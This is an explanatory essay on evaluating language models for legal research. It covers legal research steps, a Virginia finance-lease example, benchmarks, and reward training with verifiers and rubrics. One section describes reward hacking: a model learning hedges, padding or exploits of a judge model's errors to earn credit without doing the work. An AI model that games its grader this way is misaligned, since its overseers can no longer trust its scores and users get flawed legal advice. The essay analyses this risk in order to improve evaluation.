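# Evaluating language models on legal research when answers cannot be checked automatically

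## What legal research requires and why its results are hard to check

Legal research means finding the law that governs a question, confirming that it is still valid, and reasoning from it to an answer. Lawyers do it before they advise a client, negotiate a deal or go to court, and even a small error, such as missing one exception, can turn good advice into bad. Several companies now sell research tools that run on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These tools are hard to evaluate because no program can certify that a legal answer is right. Tests therefore depend on lawyers, who write the questions and the reference answers and do at least some of the grading.

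### The steps of legal research

Legal research relies on authority, meaning legal sources that support a legal conclusion. In the United States, these are mostly statutes (laws that legislatures enact), regulations (rules that government agencies issue under those statutes) and court decisions. A decision that later courts follow, or at least take into account, is a precedent. Secondary sources, such as treatises, legal encyclopedias and law review articles, explain the law but are not law themselves.

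Which authorities count depends on the jurisdiction, meaning the state or national legal system whose law applies to the dispute. Controlling, or binding, authority is what the court deciding the question must follow. A Virginia trial court must apply Virginia's statutes and follow the Supreme Court of Virginia. It may find an Iowa decision on the same point persuasive, but it is free to disagree. CALI's *The Research Process*, a chapter of an open textbook for law students, advises looking for binding authority first and turning to other states only if that authority does not settle the question.

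Before any of this, the researcher has to frame the issue by identifying the parties, the facts that matter, which jurisdiction's law applies, and the exact question. Framing guides the whole search because legal sources use terms that clients do not. In CALI's example, someone looking for a defence to a copyright claim gets much further after learning the phrase "fair use". Too broad a frame produces more results than the researcher can manage, and too narrow a frame leads the researcher to miss a decision that states the right principle on different facts.

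After finding an authority, the researcher must confirm that it is good law, meaning that no court has overruled it and no legislature or agency has repealed or replaced it. Lawyers do this with a citator, a service that tracks how later cases treat a decision and flags those that criticise or reject it. The University of Illinois law library's research guide describes failure to verify the status of a precedent as professional incompetence. Citators are fallible, however. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which competing citators disagreed at significant rates and made some "egregious errors".

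The last steps are to reconcile sources that conflict or overlap and to apply the result to the client's facts. Two courts may have read the same statute differently, or a federal regulation may conflict with a state rule. In practice, lawyers do not follow these steps in a strict order. A lawyer who starts writing often finds that a sentence has no authority to support it and goes back to searching.

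### How language models take on the task

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI testing company Vals AI, follows the steps above fairly closely. Practising attorneys wrote its 413 open-ended questions on U.S. law. Language models answer them as agents, which means they work in many steps and use tools such as search. The software that gives an agent its tools, limits and instructions is called a harness. This benchmark's harness lets the agent search the web, search a public database of court opinions, open web pages, query documents it has already fetched, and submit an answer. The agent has three hours per question.

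Many commercial tools rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database for relevant documents and the model writes its answer from them. Vendors have made large promises for this design. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) quotes the legal publisher Lexis advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A hallucination is false content presented as fact, such as an invented case. The paper notes that none of the vendors had offered clear evidence for such claims. Even if a vendor kept this promise, a working link would show only that a document exists, not whether it controls the question.

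### A worked example: the refrigerated trailers

Vals AI has published five of its questions. One, P-005, concerns a Virginia corporation that hauls refrigerated freight. In early 2024 the haulier went to a national manufacturer, chose a refrigerated trailer model and negotiated the specifications. A Virginia finance company, the lessor, then bought two trailers for $85,000 each and leased them to the haulier for 60 months at $2,200 per trailer per month. Before signing, the haulier received a complete copy of the lessor's purchase agreement, which included the manufacturer's two-year warranty. The lease contains no warranty from the lessor, directs equipment claims to the manufacturer, and makes the haulier's payments "absolute and unconditional".

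Four months after delivery, the compressors in both trailers failed. The manufacturer agreed to fix them, but two months later it filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy (liquidation), and the trustee confirmed that it would not honour warranty claims. The haulier has stopped paying. Can it do that, and is the lessor responsible for the defective trailers?

The answer to both questions is no under Virginia's version of Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code. Article 2A is a model law on leases of goods that states enact with their own changes.

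The answer depends on what kind of lease this is. The Code of Virginia's *Part 1. General Provisions* defines a lease as a "finance lease" if the lessor does not select, manufacture or supply the goods, if the lessor acquires them in connection with the lease, and if one of four disclosure conditions holds, such as the lessee receiving a copy of the purchase contract before signing. Here, the haulier chose the trailers, the lessor bought them in order to lease them, and the haulier received the copy before signing. The lease is not a consumer lease, because the lessee in a consumer lease must be an individual who leases mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

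The controlling rule is in the Code of Virginia's *§ 8.2A-407. Irrevocable promises*. In a finance lease that is not a consumer lease, the lessee's promises become "irrevocable and independent upon the lessee's acceptance of the goods". Lawyers call this a hell-or-high-water rule. Once the haulier has accepted the trailers, it owes the rent whether or not they work. The claim against the lessor fails because the Code of Virginia's *Part 2. Formation and Construction of Lease Contract* exempts finance lessors from the implied warranties that goods are fit for their ordinary use and for the lessee's particular purpose. In exchange, the lessee gets the benefit of the supplier's warranties. The haulier's warranty claim is therefore against the manufacturer, which is bankrupt.

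The model law's drafters wrote an Official Comment on this section, which UniCourt's *Part 1. General Provisions* prints beside an older copy of Virginia's text. In the comment, they work through an almost identical case, with the same 60-month term, and reach the same result.

Several provisions could have changed the answer. The Code of Virginia's *Article B. Default by Lessor* lets some lessees revoke their acceptance, but in a business finance lease they can do so only if the lessor's assurances induced the acceptance or the lease allows revocation for the lessor's defaults. Lessees can ordinarily deduct damages from rent too, though that right is subject to § 8.2A-407. The Official Comment adds fraud and duress as exceptions. Section 8.2A-209(3) contains a less obvious one. If the manufacturer and the lessor had agreed to change or cancel the purchase contract before the manufacturer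 received notice of the finance lease, the lessor would have taken on any warranties the haulier lost. Nothing in the facts triggers any of these provisions, but someone has to check each one to establish that.

Another preliminary question is whether the deal is a lease or a secured loan in the form of one. The payments total $132,000 per trailer over the term, and the facts omit who keeps the trailers at the end. The natural reading is that this is an ordinary lease, but that is still an interpretation.

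A program could check some of this. It could confirm that § 8.2A-407 exists, that a link in the answer opens it, and that any quoted words appear on the page. Even these checks can give misleading results. Subsection (3), which preserves hell-or-high-water clauses in the contract itself, is ungrammatical in Virginia's published text because several words are missing. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) web page reproduces an answer by Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, that quotes the subsection with the missing words included, much as they appear in California's enactment (Public.Law, *CA Com Code Section 10407*). A program comparing text would report a false quotation, whereas a lawyer would see a sound legal point and what looks like a clerical error in the code. The lawyer might still object to the quotation marks around words the Virginia page does not contain.

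The steps that decide the case require judgment. The facts never state whether the haulier accepted the trailers. Under § 8.2A-515, acceptance occurs when the lessee has had a reasonable opportunity to inspect the goods and then either signals that it will keep them or fails to reject them effectively. Acceptance is easy to infer from four months without a recorded rejection, but the inference depends on a judgment about what is reasonable. That judgment and the classification of the lease determine whether § 8.2A-407 governs these facts. An answer may also omit a decisive provision, which a program that checks only the answer's text and links cannot detect. Eight of the thirteen models that Drozdov and colleagues tested did not get full marks on this question.

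### Why checking is hard

Nobody has a complete list of the authorities relevant to a legal question, so researchers can only estimate what a search missed. A search engine returns what matches the query and may miss an authority that uses different words. CALI tells students that no single sign marks the end of research, and that the working test is whether the same authorities keep turning up. That is a sensible rule for someone with a deadline, but a search that began from the wrong legal term can also keep returning the same authorities. There is also too much material to read in full. RegLab's *legal rag benchmarks* describes a test collection that the Stanford research group built from U.S. case law of 2019 to 2021, legal encyclopedia entries and the passages that support its answers. The collection holds about 900,000 passages for roughly 2,000 questions.

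Lawyers also disagree, both about the law and about whether an answer states it adequately. Vals AI kept only questions whose answers were objective enough for attorneys to agree on, which rules out strategy, client counselling and most drafting choices. Even so, when three attorneys each made 341 judgments on whether model answers met particular requirements, their agreement averaged 83.4 percent. They were marking answers to a question with an agreed solution, so lawyers probably disagree more on open points of law. Some other legal tasks have no common standard. For example, Guha and colleagues observe that the profession has no universally accepted measure of what makes a contract good.

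The law also varies with place and time, as the trailer statute shows. Virginia's legislature amended its leasing title in 2024, effective July 1, 2025. The section on the title's scope was once a single sentence and now has detailed rules for "hybrid" leases, which combine goods with services or other sales. Anyone who looks it up today reads text that was not in force when the haulier signed. A savings clause in the Code of Virginia's *2022 Amendments* generally keeps earlier transactions under the earlier law. Nothing in the facts suggests a hybrid lease, so both versions give the haulier the same answer, but a researcher has to do more work to find that out. The history note under § 8.2A-407 lists only the original act of 1991, and the code's publisher warns that such notes may be incomplete.

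The state can matter as much. New York's rule on the effect of accepting leased goods, as given in Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-A-516*, makes an exception for certain consumer leases that the supplier helped to prepare or negotiate, but Virginia's counterpart does not. A reference answer, which an expert writes and graders compare with a response, is therefore right only for a given jurisdiction on a given date. Where the law may change, Drozdov and colleagues put a date in the question and instruct the agent to answer as of that day.

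Finally, checking an answer can take as much work as producing one. To confirm that the trailer answer is complete, a reviewer has to read each section against the facts and then search independently for exceptions and later amendments, repeating the original research. Each item in Legal Research Bench took about four attorney-hours to build, or some 1,650 hours for the whole set. Grading takes additional time. Guha and colleagues describe it as typically manual in law, often with several trained reviewers to resolve disagreements, because the mistakes can be subtle. A polished answer is no easier to check. Vals AI argues that a partly correct legal answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because it may seem sound while omitting a critical point.

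## How legal tasks differ from mathematics and coding as tests and as training targets

A computer can check many answers in mathematics and programming, whereas checking a legal answer can take a lawyer hours. Automatic checking makes tests easy to score and lets developers train models on the scores. Legal scores from 2026 only partly support the common argument that language models therefore advance faster in mathematics and code than in law.

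### How a verifier grades a proof or a program

A verifier is a program that decides without human judgment whether an answer is correct. For proofs, the verifier is a proof checker such as Lean. Someone states the theorem in the checker's formal language, and the mathematician or model writes the proof in the same language. The checker then tests whether each step follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms, earlier theorems or previous steps. It accepts the proof only if every step passes, and an accepted proof is correct however long or strange it is. A human still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that usually takes far less reading than the proof would.

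For a program, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. This is weaker than a proof check because it covers only those inputs. A function that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes tests on 2023 and 2024 but fails on 1900. More tests narrow the gap. On an Epoch AI podcast, the engineer Tom Adamczewski describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The model can run the original program on any input and compare the output with its own, so it can judge its progress fairly well. Lawyers can't check their work this way, because they can't put any question they like to a court and get a ruling.

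### How the grade becomes training

Developers use the same checks in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In each round, the model writes several answers to a problem, and the verifier gives each one a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the rewarded answers more likely.

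One widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. The training loop can run over many thousands of problems without human involvement.

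*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes how programs checked the model's answers during training. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For competition programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The model was also rewarded, with equal weight, for using the right format. DeepSeek did not use a neural reward model (a second network trained to score answers) for these reasoning tasks because it had found such models prone to reward hacking. In reward hacking, the model being trained learns to score well without doing the task well.

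According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used a reward model for free-form answers, including creative writing, that rules could not grade. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the full R1 model was first trained on reasoning with only rule-based rewards, and that rewards for helpfulness were added only in the last stage. Legal memos belong with the open-ended tasks trained in that last stage.

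Verifiable rewards also have problems. A check on the final answer accepts a right answer reached by bad reasoning, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), another survey, describes work that adds penalties for spurious steps in mathematics. The reason the training works is also not always clear. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) cites a finding that random and even incorrect rewards improved some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math, about as much as correct ones did. A gain after this kind of training is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model learned anything from the verifier.

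### Why comparing text fails on a legal memo

Automated grading by exact match gives credit only if an answer is identical to the reference answer. This works when the answer is a single number, as in many mathematics problems, but it can reject a correct legal answer because of its wording. For the question about the refrigerated trailers, one correct answer might open with "No on both counts" and another with "The haulier must keep paying", and exact match would fail at least one of them.

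Word-overlap scores are less strict. One common formula doubles the number of words the two texts share and divides by their combined length. Suppose the reference answer is "The haulier may not stop paying rent once it has accepted the trailers." An otherwise identical answer that omits "not" gives wrong legal advice but scores 0.96 out of 1. The sentence "Rent remains due whether or not the refrigeration works" is correct but scores 0.27.

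Differences in length make this worse. Reference answers in Legal Research Bench average 536 words. Drozdov and colleagues found that answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words and those from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini about 350. Even if it contained every word of an average reference answer, an answer of Sonnet's length could get an overlap score of at most 0.38. An answer of GPT-5.4-mini's length could get up to 0.79. But when the answers were graded with attorneys' rubrics, which list required points, Sonnet came third of thirteen models and GPT-5.4-mini came last.

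Researchers have often avoided the problem of checking legal answers by choosing tasks with short answers. Kelsall, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models*, reviewed 140 papers on legal uses. Of the studies on predicting court judgments, 96% treated the task as classification, for example into guilty and not guilty. A program can easily score these predictions, but classifying outcomes is a small part of what a lawyer does with a case. Kelsall and colleagues also criticise studies that scored generated text by plain accuracy, which they call "not fit for purpose".

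Some parts of a research answer can be rewarded automatically. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training method for questions that require several documents. It rewards the model for an answer that exactly matches the reference answer and, separately, for the share of relevant sources it cites. A legal version could check whether an answer to the trailer question cites § 8.2A-407, but the citation reward would be the same if the answer then told the haulier to stop paying.

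### What giving up easy grading costs

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* declared the usual design for reasoning benchmarks obsolete. These benchmarks used text-only tasks that were short (several hours at most for an expert), had easily graded output, and were ones on which human experts still beat the models. The essay's main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the best models now score too high for it to distinguish between them. The essay recommends dropping at least one of the four features, which takes more time and money.

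Mathematics benchmarks can use problems that no human has solved, as long as a program can check the solutions. Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of such problems, all of which mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. It gives up the requirement that humans outperform models but keeps easy grading. Law lacks this option, because if no expert can answer a legal question, nobody can write the reference answer or recognise a good response. Tests of open-ended legal research therefore have to use questions that experts can answer and give up easy grading instead.

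Having attorneys grade the answers would take many hours on top of those spent writing the questions. Rubrics in Legal Research Bench average 9.4 criteria, so grading one model on all 413 questions takes about 3,900 judgments, and grading thirteen models takes about 50,000. At one minute per judgment, attorneys would need more than 800 hours to grade the thirteen models and about 65 more for each new one. Drozdov and colleagues instead used a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, after comparing its verdicts with those of attorneys on a sample.

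Epoch's staff are uneasy about that compromise. On the podcast, Adamczewski sorts benchmarks into those that an algorithm scores, those that a model judges and those that people judge. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, likes the first and third kinds. Burnham calls the second tempting but is unsure how much to trust it, and is more comfortable when the rubric is very specific. The example is APEX-Agents, which includes corporate law tasks and where a criterion can be as narrow as whether the answer states that a named contract clause was violated.

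Epoch also suggests using judging that people already do. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' proofs. For law, Epoch asks whether an AI system could publish a law review article. That would be worth trying, but editors choose articles partly for originality, which a client with a practical legal problem may not need.

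### Which tests developers put forward

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists 231 benchmarks that eleven developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of the fifteen most popular, none is specifically about law and three test coding. The study classes ten as testing mathematics, but those ten include general-knowledge tests with some mathematics in them, as well as GPQA Diamond, whose questions the study itself divides among physics, chemistry and biology. Four are purely mathematical: two editions of AIME (an American competition), HMMT and MATH.

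Law accounts for 7.3% of the questions in the five most popular benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 30.4% for science. The vast majority of these law questions have a fixed answer.

The study is good evidence of what developers advertise but weaker evidence of what they train on, because announcements are partly marketing and developers also run tests that they never publish. Over 2025, developers included mathematics and coding less often in release announcements and tests of agents more often. Legal research with a search tool is closer to the tests of agents.

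### Do legal scores lag?

Scores on legal tests have mostly kept rising, which suggests that developers are not neglecting law. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, has run its own benchmark since 2024. According to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026), scores rose from 60% for the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to 90% for the generation of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. In one task, a model has to separate out-of-court statements that are not hearsay from hearsay that a court may admit anyway. Early models confused the two, but most current ones get them right. Harvey designed the benchmark itself and benefits from the impression that models are good at law. But it also reports working with AI labs to improve their models' legal abilities, which counts against the idea that the labs ignore law.

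LegalBench, an older collection of short legal reasoning tasks, is close to its ceiling. Claude Fable 5 leads Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) leaderboard for October with 88.56%, only about four points above the 84.32% scored by an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025. The small gain could mean that progress has slowed or that some of the remaining questions have disputable answers, but the leaderboard doesn't show which.

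Scores on open-ended research have risen faster. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the original thirteen models, met every criterion and gave citations that checked out on 42.9% of all 413 questions. On the 208 private test questions, it did so on 91, or 43.75%. On the leaderboard that Drozdov and colleagues updated on November 5, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fully answered 116 of the same 208, or 55.77%, and 23 models ranked above Opus 4.8. This improvement took only months, since all thirteen original models came out between February and June 2026.

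One possible reason for the rise is that developers trained on questions similar to those in the private test. Vals AI offers another 200 questions for licence, with the same mix of topics and difficulty, and these would make excellent practice material. There is no sign that any developer trained on them, and practising on realistic legal questions might produce real skill anyway.

The best evidence for the lag comes from the same leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models did worse than their GPT-5.6 counterparts:

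| Model | Fully correct, of 208 | Tokens per question | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 7.5 million | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82 | 1.5 million | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 60 | 3.5 million | 24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80 | 1.7 million | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86 | 7.9 million | 70 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 54 | 7.2 million | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76 | 8.9 million | 40 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63 | 5.8 million | 42 |

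This could be because OpenAI put its training effort elsewhere, but there are several other possible explanations.

Chance might explain the 18-question gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is close to the largest gap we could reasonably expect between two equally good models run once each. Chance does not plausibly explain the 40-question gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, or why all four of the newer Sol, Terra and Luna models scored lower than the GPT-5.6 models with the same names.

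Effort is a more plausible explanation. GPT-6 Astra used a fifth as many tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) as GPT-5.6 Sol and took a third of the time. Developers let users choose how long a model reasons, so a lower setting could reduce accuracy without any loss of legal ability. However, Drozdov and colleagues found that models which took more steps or cost more were not reliably more accurate. They compared different models, so their finding does not show how reducing one model's effort affects its accuracy. The Terra results are harder to explain by effort, because both versions used similar numbers of tokens and took the same time. But the newer version cost $3.22 per question, compared with $7.91 for the older one, so it may be a smaller model under the same name.

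The harness can also affect scores. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) is a rerun of a Harvey benchmark in which agents draft legal work from files. Vals AI changed the harness to prompt models that stop without formally finishing and to make sure work saved under certain folder names reaches the graders. Neither problem has anything to do with law. In Legal Research Bench, the provider's content filter blocked Claude Sonnet 5's answer to the trailer question, so the missing answer does not reflect a mistake about leases.

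OpenAI's models also recovered on the Harvey benchmark, where GPT-6 Astra completed 7.08% of tasks and the later GPT-6.2 Astra completed 16.25%. A score on one legal benchmark may be a poor predictor of scores on another. Claude Fable 5.1 was one question short of first place on Legal Research Bench, but its successor, Fable 5.2, completed only 5% of Harvey's tasks.

Any lag behind coding may also come from differences in harnesses, the software built around the models. *Of Monsters, Men, and Lawyers*, a blog post by a lawyer with more than fifteen years in practice, points out that companies have spent enormous sums on harnesses for coding and far less on harnesses for law. On this view, people who call language models great at coding are praising the models and their harnesses together. If so, legal tools could catch up without any change in how the labs train their models.

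Language models have improved at legal tasks, but the evidence fits well with the view that developers find it easier to train and advertise skills that a program can check. OpenAI's scores suggest that a developer's models can also get worse at legal tasks from one generation to the next, but they do not show that a focus on mathematics or coding was the reason.

### Rubrics as training rewards

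If law's trouble is the missing verifier, a rubric might stand in for one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this idea in medicine and science. Each question comes with a list of criteria, each with a weight for its importance. A model judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all of them:

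r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check. The rest of the training loop stays the same.

The weighted score in Legal Research Bench, which gives partial credit, has this form, so a developer with enough legal rubrics could train on them directly. The stricter rule, under which an answer must meet every criterion, makes a poor reward for hard questions because all the attempts may score zero. Partial credit solves that problem, but its leniency matters in law. Suppose a rubric has one criterion worth three points, for the central conclusion, two worth two points each and seven worth one point each. An answer that gets only the central conclusion wrong still earns 11 of 14 points, or 79%.

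Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 questions in each field, with 16 answers per question. Larger models wrote the rubrics from reference answers. Results were better when the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall mark than when software added up fixed weights. The relative gain over training on a judge's overall mark without a rubric was up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and 7% on GPQA Diamond.

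In a further experiment that bears more directly on law, the team trained a model on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others. With rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers, the trained model scored 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% with human-written rubrics. When the rubric-writing model had no reference answer, the score fell to 32.0%, barely above the 31.7% from having a judge compare answers with the reference without a rubric. Generic criteria that applied to every question, such as conciseness, also did worse. So a model can do much of the drafting, but it needs an expert's answer to work from, which is the expensive part in law.

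The method has since spread. It appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites it alongside related methods for creative writing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work that combined verifiable rewards on closed problems with rubric rewards on open ones and got better results than using either alone. None of this shows how well rubric training works for legal research, where the model must also find the law.

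### How a model can learn to please the grader

Training reinforces whatever earns reward, including answers that the grader credits by mistake. Suppose that 16 answers to a legal question all omit a required exception, but the grader gives one of them credit for the phrase "subject to any applicable exceptions." That answer has the highest reward in its group, so the algorithm makes such phrasing more likely. After enough rounds, the model may regularly produce hedges that earn credit while still failing to identify the exception.

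Language-model judges make enough errors to matter in training. GPT-5.4, the judge in Legal Research Bench, passed about one in six of the criteria that most of the attorneys had marked as unmet. If its errors on different answers were independent, at least one of 16 deficient answers would get undeserved credit about 95% of the time. But the errors probably cluster, because a judge tends to repeat the same kinds of error. Clustering would make undeserved credit rarer in some groups of answers, but it would also let the model being trained learn to exploit the judge's consistent errors.

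Scoring can also encourage long answers. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models based on human preferences tend to favor length and formatting. A specific rubric helps, since padding alone does not meet a criterion. But if a rubric lists only what a correct answer must contain, a model can improve its chances of a high score by mentioning every rule that might be relevant. One remedy is to include criteria for errors to avoid, as Gunjal and colleagues did, so that wrong statements lower the score. On Legal Research Bench, higher-scoring models do tend to write longer answers, but Drozdov and colleagues think this mostly reflects ability, and GPT-5.5 came second with answers of only about 990 words.

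"Rubrics as Rewards" used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, as judge in training and in its main HealthBench evaluation, so some of the 31% gain could come from learning to satisfy that judge rather than from better answers. The smaller gain on GPQA Diamond is more reassuring, because those questions are multiple choice with known answers. Open-ended legal research has no equivalent check, so a developer that trained on legal rubrics would need lawyers, or at least a different judge model, to grade the result.

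## How the questions and reference answers are written, and by whom

Mathematics benchmarks can take their problems from competitions that already have official answers. Law has no comparable stock of research questions, partly because the answers lawyers write for clients are confidential. Someone therefore has to write new questions, decide which ones to keep and settle the reference answers, and each of these decisions affects what a score means.

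### One question from draft to use

Fifteen practising U.S. attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, were paid to write and review the questions in Legal Research Bench. Each question comes with a reference answer, a list of the sources that support it and a rubric. Drozdov and colleagues report that the source lists average 6.2 entries and that the longest has 23. The rubric for the trailer question has 12 criteria.

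The attorney starts from the kind of problem that comes up in practice and invents the facts. This keeps client secrets out of the test and prevents a model from passing by repeating the outcome of a published case. The second protection is only partial. The haulier in Rockbridge County is fictional, but the Official Comment to the model law works through nearly the same lease, and that comment is probably in the training data of a model trained on much of the web.

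Still, models do poorly on these questions from memory alone. When Drozdov and colleagues ran the same thirteen models without any tools, Claude Opus 4.8's share of fully correct answers fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. Some of that drop may come from citations, since a model without a browser has to recall web addresses. But its partial-credit score also fell, from 85.4% to 63.0%. If the models had memorised the answers, losing the search tools would have lowered their scores much less.

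The attorneys wrote the reference answers themselves and used AI only for light copyediting. A model-written reference answer could contain a misreading that other models share, and those models would earn credit for repeating it.

If the law may change, the attorney also specifies the date as of which the question should be answered. The published trailer question has no such date, but Virginia's later amendments don't affect its answer.

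At least one other attorney then reviews the item independently before Vals AI assigns it to the public, licensed or private group. Drozdov and colleagues count only the private questions towards the current leaderboard.

The fifteen attorneys spent roughly 1,650 hours on the set, an average of 110 hours each, or nearly three full working weeks. *Building GenAI Benchmarks* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2024) notes that lawyers can charge clients more than $1,000 an hour. At that rate the set would have cost about $1.65 million, or $4,000 a question, though Vals AI may well have paid less. The chapter gives the example of CUAD, a dataset of 13,000 expert labels on 500 contracts. Volunteers did the labelling, which the project estimated would otherwise have cost over $2 million.

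The expense keeps the group of writers small. If the fifteen attorneys shared the work equally, each wrote about 28 questions. One attorney who regularly required more authorities than the others would make a noticeable share of the benchmark harder.

### Questions from law firms

Six law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, supplied the 200 U.S. research questions for *VLAIR*, an earlier Vals AI study published in October 2025. They also supplied ideal answers, citations and notes on what would count as correct. The study tested ChatGPT and three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage).

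Each question included an instruction about where to look, such as "Search California primary law to answer this question." Vals AI added these instructions because some of the products let users filter by jurisdiction. The instructions also made the task easier, since working out whose law applies is part of legal research. In two of the 200 questions, the instruction gave the wrong jurisdiction. Vals AI discovered both mistakes only after it had collected the answers. It corrected one question and ran it again, but had to drop the other because the vendors had by then shut off access. Three of the four AI products and the lawyers who took the same test had identified the mistake in the dropped question and answered under the right law.

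The published sample has subtler problems, such as a reference answer that was already out of date when Vals AI collected the responses. The question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer was three as of March 2025, with a note that Colorado's programme would end on July 1. Vals AI collected the responses during the first three weeks of July. A fixed answer date, as in Legal Research Bench, would have prevented this.

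Another question asks whether California law allows rescission (undoing the sale) or treble damages when a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker. The printed reference answer covers rescission and ordinary damages but omits treble damages. In its commentary on the question, Vals AI treats treble damages as a right under the statute.

Vals AI asked the firms for a "minimum correct reference answer" so that evaluators wouldn't have to research every question themselves. Evaluators could depart from a reference answer that had minor errors or gaps, which was sensible, but an evaluator who hasn't researched the question may not notice them.

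The firms' set also includes plain lookups, which Legal Research Bench leaves out. One asks for the new dollar thresholds in a commodities regulation, and every participant scored between 98% and 100% on it. Because of these lookups and differences in the scoring rules, the AI products' averages of 74% to 78% in that study can't be read as better than the 42.9% that Opus 4.8 later scored on Legal Research Bench.

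### Questions that models fail

*Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) describes how Harvey and its data supplier, Snorkel AI, built a set of legal research questions by choosing U.S. case-law problems that leading models could not solve even with web search. In one problem, the buyer of a Delaware company's assets owes the seller further payments that depend on later results. The buyer then reorganises the business in ways that may reduce those payments, and the model must assess whether this breaches the contract.

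Toulme recognizes that the easiest way to make a benchmark hard is to make it esoteric. To avoid this, Harvey started with realistic tasks, such as writing a research memo or finding the best case to cite for a proposition, and looked for ones the models failed.

This rule lowers scores by design. A low score on such a set shows that hard questions exist, but not how often a lawyer would meet one. The score can also rise later without any improvement in the model. Suppose that a model always fails 500 of 1,000 candidate questions and has an even chance on each of the other 500, so its true success rate is 25%. The company runs the model once and keeps the 750 or so questions that it fails, which gives it a score of 0% on that set. If the company runs the set again, the same model will solve about 125 of the 750 questions, or 17%.

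The filter can also distort comparisons between models. A model that helped select the questions is at a disadvantage against an equally good model with different weaknesses. Toulme doesn't name the models Harvey used, so readers can't adjust for this.

Harvey defines failure as meeting less than 60% of the criteria, the point below which it found answers unhelpful. Toulme argues that a slightly wrong analysis still gives the lawyer a head start if it cites the main cases. Vals AI, by contrast, holds that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one. An answer that meets 80% of the criteria but misses the decisive exception would be helpful by Harvey's threshold but a failure on Legal Research Bench. Which rule is better depends on the user, because the head start helps a lawyer who plans to redo the analysis but not someone who plans to act on the answer.

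The selection is efficient for Harvey's stated purpose of finding out where models fail and building better tools, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how often a research tool answers correctly.

### Questions on which lawyers agree

Legal Research Bench's agreement rule removes questions about contested law. In their chapter, Guha and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a legal claim will succeed. Lawyers can agree that some claims are frivolous and that others are almost sure to win. In the "murky middle", equally competent lawyers reach different conclusions for good reasons, so there is no firm answer to grade against. Dropping such questions makes the remaining grades more trustworthy, but it also excludes many of the problems on which a client would most want careful research.

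The rule still allows some questions about legal disagreement, because attorneys can agree that two courts have ruled differently and can often agree on which decision controls. Of the 413 questions, 27 concern consensus or disagreement across courts, and 25 involve conflicting precedents.

Excluding contested questions may have raised the scores. Drozdov and colleagues found that models fully answered 20.4% of the questions that required reconciling several authorities, compared with 29.9% of the rest. The gap remained after they allowed for the length of the rubric and the number of sources. The exclusion would have raised scores if truly contested questions are harder still, but this is only a guess, because a fair grader would have to accept more than one conclusion on such questions.

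Guha and colleagues suggest keeping contested questions but asking the model to set out the best arguments for each side instead of predicting who wins. This task is closer to what distinguishes good lawyers, but the free-form answers are even harder to grade.

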